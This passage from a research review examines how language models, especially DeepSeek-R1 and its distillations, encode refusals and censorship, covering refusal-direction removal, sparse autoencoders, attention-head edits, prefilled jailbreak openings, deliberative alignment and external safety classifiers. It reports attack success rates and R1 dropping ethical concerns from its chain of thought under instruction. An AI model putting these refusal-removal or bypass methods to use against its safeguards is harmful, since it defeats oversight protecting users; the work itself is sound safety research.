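Facts that no method recovers are harder to classify. After honesty fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model still mostly contradicted 20.2% of the facts and never mentioned another 6.6%. It may never have learned them, or the censorship may have survived the training. An intervention can also damage a model's access to a fact. After Frank's edit, Qwen3-8B described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, which looked like ignorance. But Qwen3-32B with its refusal direction removed recovered 85.7% of the facts, so stopping refusals need not cause such errors, at least in a larger model with some repair training.

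The test also favors facts that a model is likely to have learned. The researchers asked for questions about the best-known aspects of each subject and kept facts that GPT-4.1 mini stated repeatedly. Such facts appear in many books and web pages, so a developer would struggle to filter them all out of the training data. *Refusal Steering* similarly notes that Qwen3 can describe several viewpoints on subjects it normally refuses to discuss. Obscure events, such as a local protest recorded only in a few deleted posts, could be missing from the same models.

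Finding out whether R1-1776's facts came from R1 or from Perplexity's training would require repeating that training with half of the topics left out. If the retrained model still answered accurately on the omitted topics, the facts must have come from R1. If it answered freely but inaccurately, the training would have removed the censorship on those topics without supplying the knowledge.

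## Whether the findings hold for full-size and proprietary models

Most of the models whose internals researchers have examined in this work have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and its training ended with a reinforcement learning stage that the distilled models did not have. Commercial assistants such as GPT-5 and Claude are even harder to compare because their makers keep the weights private.

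### Inside the full R1

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes internal work on the full R1. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying neural networks, trained two sparse autoencoders on R1's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

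f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second keeps the number of active features small. Each feature has its own direction, a column of D, and researchers work out what the feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Unlike difference-in-means, the method doesn't require choosing two groups of prompts in advance, so it could reveal a refusal feature that nobody was looking for.

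Goodfire trained one of its autoencoders on general reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. The release's name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, suggests that both use activations from layer 37 of R1's 61 layers. The autoencoders learned features for behaviors such as backtracking, but Goodfire reports nothing about refusal or censorship. This is weak evidence that R1 lacks such features, because an autoencoder learns features that occur in its training data, and mathematics problems rarely lead to refusals.

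Goodfire's steering experiments are more informative. Steering R1 failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only after R1 had written an opening phrase restating the question. More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought start with "Okay". Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this opening almost as part of the prompt. That would fit the finding that the wording of the first sentence often determines whether two distilled models refuse, though Goodfire did not test refusals. Having to wait for the opening phrase also complicates any attempt to steer R1 away from censorship, because R1's typical censored answer has an empty chain of thought and never reaches that phrase.

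Goodfire also found that steering some features too strongly made R1 return to its original behavior. R1's output became incoherent only at even higher strengths. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 detects the disturbance and corrects for it, but the company had not studied the effect systematically. If this effect is common, a researcher who steered a feature at only one high strength and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

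### What distillation changes

Distillation can change a model so much that the distilled model is a poor guide to its starting model or its teacher. *aiXamine* compared the last-layer activations of two R1 distillations with those of their starting models, using 50 sentiment-classification prompts with misleading changes in wording. The average cosine similarity was 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.07 for Qwen2.5-14B. It was 0.83 and 0.53 for versions of the same two models that another developer had distilled differently.

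At the end of a prompt, a model's last layer mostly encodes the next word. An R1 distillation is about to start reasoning at that point, while an ordinary model is about to answer, so their last-layer activations could differ for that reason alone. Activations in the middle layers, where researchers usually find refusal directions, could be much more alike. The paper's conclusion that R1 distillation restructures the model's representations may therefore not hold for those layers.

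*aiXamine* also reports that R1 distillation cut the Llama model's score on altered classification questions from 56.9 to 2.6. The questions have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score at least 33, and the distilled model was probably failing to give recognizable answers. The paper attributes the drop to training on a teacher's text without any correction of the student's own output. R1 learned from its own output during reinforcement learning, so if this explanation is right, the weakness is limited to the distilled models.

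*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader comparison of 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreak techniques. It did not include the full R1, but R1's distillations were one of the three most vulnerable families. The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reason before answering, so a chain of thought does not by itself make a model unsafe.

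Distillation had its largest effect on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers added misleading guidance to the end of the prompt, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after it. Li and colleagues say the starting model was Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek says it was Llama 3.3, so some of the difference may come from comparing the wrong versions. Distillation made two Qwen models safer against the same attack, so the paper's phrase "systematic degradation" overstates its results.

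Its scoring also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage, because it marks a response unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer is unsafe. On one benchmark, four models that can either reason or answer directly were tested both ways, and 9.3% of their direct responses were unsafe, compared with 16.3% when they reasoned first. Counting only the final answers lowered the second figure to 10.8%. Most of the increase was therefore due to unsafe reasoning, which a commercial service can hide from its users.

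Size had no consistent effect on safety. Larger models were more vulnerable in most of the families Li and colleagues compared, but less vulnerable in Google's Gemma family. In *aiXamine*, the overall score, which also covers privacy and accuracy, rose from 59.0 for the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 for the one with 4 billion, but was only 3 points higher still for the one with 27 billion. Above a few billion parameters, differences in training seem to matter more than size. A small model could therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a large one that had the same training, but the distilled models did not have the same training as R1.

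### Do larger models spread refusal over more heads?

Frank compared four pairs of models from the same generation, using the two attention-head tests described earlier. One test weakens the political or safety signal in one head, and the other swaps a head's activations between a sensitive prompt and a neutral one. The table shows the result for the head each test selected.

| Smaller → larger model | Weakening one head (nats per token) | Swapping one head (share of gap) |
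|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B → Phi-4 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

An effect of x nats multiplies the typical probability of each token by eˣ. Weakening the strongest head made each token of the ordinary answer about 2.5 times as likely in Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.6% more likely in Qwen2.5-72B.

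The first test gave a smaller effect in the larger model of every pair, as one would expect if large models spread refusal over more heads. But the number of heads can't explain the whole drop. Qwen2.5-72B has 5,120 heads, about 6.5 times as many as Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784. Spreading the same total effect evenly over all heads would therefore reduce each head's share by a factor of about 6.5, but the measured effect fell by a factor of 57.

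Part of the drop probably comes from the method. The first test measures a raw change, so its result also shrinks if the two prompts produce less difference in the larger model to begin with. The swap test corrects for this by expressing its result as a share of that difference, and its results fell much less in three pairs and rose in the fourth.

The search may also have missed the most important heads in the larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, with swap effects of 1.3% and 2.0%. In all four pairs, the head chosen for the swap test was relatively deeper in the larger model, and the reason isn't clear from Frank's data.

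Small models can show small effects too. Weakening the strongest head had an effect of only 0.015 in Mistral-7B, about the same as in Qwen2.5-72B, but 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B. These results don't establish that refusal becomes more distributed as models grow. A better test would be to edit groups of heads in both models of a pair and count how many refusals remain. Frank tested no models above 72 billion parameters, so extending the trend to R1 would be a guess.

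### Training a model to reason about a written policy

OpenAI's method for making reasoning models safer, deliberative alignment, differs considerably from DeepSeek's published recipe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to align reasoning models using selected chains of thought. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, explain the steps:

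1. Developers collect harmful and harmless prompts and label each with a safety category, such as self-harm or privacy.
2. A reasoning model receives a prompt p together with the written policy for its category, s. It writes a chain of thought c that applies the policy, followed by an answer r.
3. A reward model filters out the poor responses.
4. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune a model on what is left.
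5. Reinforcement learning with a reward model often follows.

The important change is between steps 2 and 4. The teacher generates its text with the policy in view,

(c, r) ~ π_teacher(· | s, p)

but training minimises −log π(c, r | p), where the policy is missing. To reproduce the reasoning, the model has to learn which rules apply and recall them itself. In OpenAI's original version, the model that wrote the examples could also be the one that learned from them.

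Such training could make refusals deeper, because it trains the model to reason its way from a request to a refusal. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this when they began the responses of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with a misleading opening. On one benchmark, 35.2% of its responses were unsafe with reasoning switched off, and none were unsafe with it switched on. The chain of thought evidently helped the model recover from the bad start.

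On ordinary prompts, reasoning seems to matter less. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other open reasoning models, none of them distilled from R1. A probe reading the activation at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt the model refused and one it answered, the probe correctly picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. A probe given only the token itself, without the activation, did little or no better than chance.

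Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If a share q of the answers are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, it averaged less than 0.2 in every model. A value of 0.2 corresponds to about 95% agreement.

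Early predictability is therefore not just a side effect of distillation from R1. It also doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, and a good decision about them should be predictable. GPT-OSS-20B settled on a decision more gradually in the earlier experiment on prompts with mixed outcomes, where deliberation has the most room to affect the decision. Ri and colleagues also note that much larger models may behave differently.

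Pathmanathan and Huang found that deliberative alignment can leave a small model's old behavior partly in place. They trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning written mostly by R1 distillations. When a trained model gave an unsafe response, its activations were closer to those of the starting model than when it gave a safe one. Sampling eight responses and choosing the one least like the starting model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, though scores on a general knowledge test fell by 11%.

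These student models are weak evidence about OpenAI's models. Pathmanathan and Huang trained only a small set of added parameters in each student, which makes it less surprising that its earlier behavior survived.

### R1 and commercial assistants under the same instructions

Researchers can compare models' behavior without access to the weights. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave R1 and five other models the same 300 items, each in a plain version and a version with added pressure. All six models then labeled the responses without being told which model wrote each one, and a model's label for its own response did not count.

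One set of 100 items asked for help with something mildly questionable. In the version without pressure, R1 challenged the premise of the request in 57% of cases. The other version told the models to leave out ethical considerations.

| Model | Complied but objected | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |
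| Qwen3.7-Max | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% |

R1 never objected before complying. In 83 of the 100 cases, it raised the ethical concern in its chain of thought and then set it aside because of the instruction. In the other 17, it did not mention the concern.

This resembles the refusal cliff in the distilled models, where signs of a coming refusal disappear just before the answer. But the requests here were mild and the user had explicitly asked for the concern to be left out, so R1 may have dropped it just to follow instructions. R1 was also the only model whose responses included its reasoning, so the others may also have raised concerns in their hidden reasoning and then dropped them.

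Commercial assistants scored both above and below R1 on a different set of items, which pressed the models to write something unkind or otherwise at odds with their values. R1 declined and offered an alternative 41% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus, 89% for GPT-5 and 23% for Gemini. The labels also depend somewhat on the judges seeing a note about what each item was meant to test. Removing the note lowered their agreement with the original labels by about 10 percentage points overall and 17 points on the items about leaving ethics out.

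Some commercial interfaces also allow a direct test of whether refusals depend on the first few tokens. Li and colleagues gave commercial models misleading openings, as in the earlier test on Llama 2.

| Model | Unsafe without the opening | Unsafe with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
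| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Gemini's result shows that a large proprietary model's refusals can be shallow in this sense. The low rates are harder to interpret. A service may treat the supplied text as an earlier message rather than the start of the model's own response, in which case the test did not control the model's opening tokens. Grok's service sometimes returned an error, which suggests that a separate safety system intervened.

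### Safeguards outside the model

Commercial companies combine refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals learned in post-training, classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection and disruption of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. These work on the same principle as the probes in research on open models, and could catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse.

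*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between a closed model's own behavior and outside filtering "empirically opaque". Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to a share m of requests and its filter misses a share f of those answers. Users then see

unsafe rate of the service = m × f

DeepSeek reports that R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions, compared with 4.3% for the filtered service. These figures imply that the filter missed about 5% of the unsafe answers. A low unsafe rate for Claude or GPT-5 could similarly come from the model, the filter or both.

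Studies of weights, by contrast, can show how easily someone could remove a downloaded model's refusals, but not how well a hosted service would block the same request.

### How far the findings carry over

The best evidence that findings carry over to larger models concerns directions in a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues found removable refusal directions in chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Jalal-Kamali found a comparable direction in Llama-3.3-70B for asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Adding this direction raised the rate of clarifying questions to 86%. Removing it cut the rate from 42% to 18% on one half of the items and from 46% to 10% on the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. R1 probably has such directions too, though removing one might damage its reasoning or have less effect than in a chat model.

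Findings about particular attention heads, or about how little data it takes to repair a model, are much less likely to carry over. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned several models on STAR-1, the roughly 1,000 safety examples described earlier. Harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 26.5% to 71.7% in GPT-OSS-20B, so the fine-tuning undid much of GPT-OSS-20B's existing safety training. A repair that works on a distilled model with weak refusals could likewise weaken the refusals of a commercial assistant.

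The main obstacle to testing the full R1 is the hardware it needs. Its weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, far more than a single graphics card can hold. Some of the most useful tests need only text, such as cutting R1's chains of thought after the first sentence and sampling many continuations, or forcing an empty chain of thought on political questions. Others require access to the model's activations, such as searching for the refusal cliff, or removing a political direction and then checking the facts in the answers. Running all of these tests on R1 and its distillations with the same prompts would show which results depend on distillation.

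Testing proprietary models in the same way would require their makers' cooperation. An outside team would need to run the model with its filters off, read and edit its activations, and compare versions from before and after safety training. The company could keep the weights private by running the researchers' code on its own computers and returning the measurements. Repeating the tests with each filter switched back on would show how much of the service's safety comes from the model.
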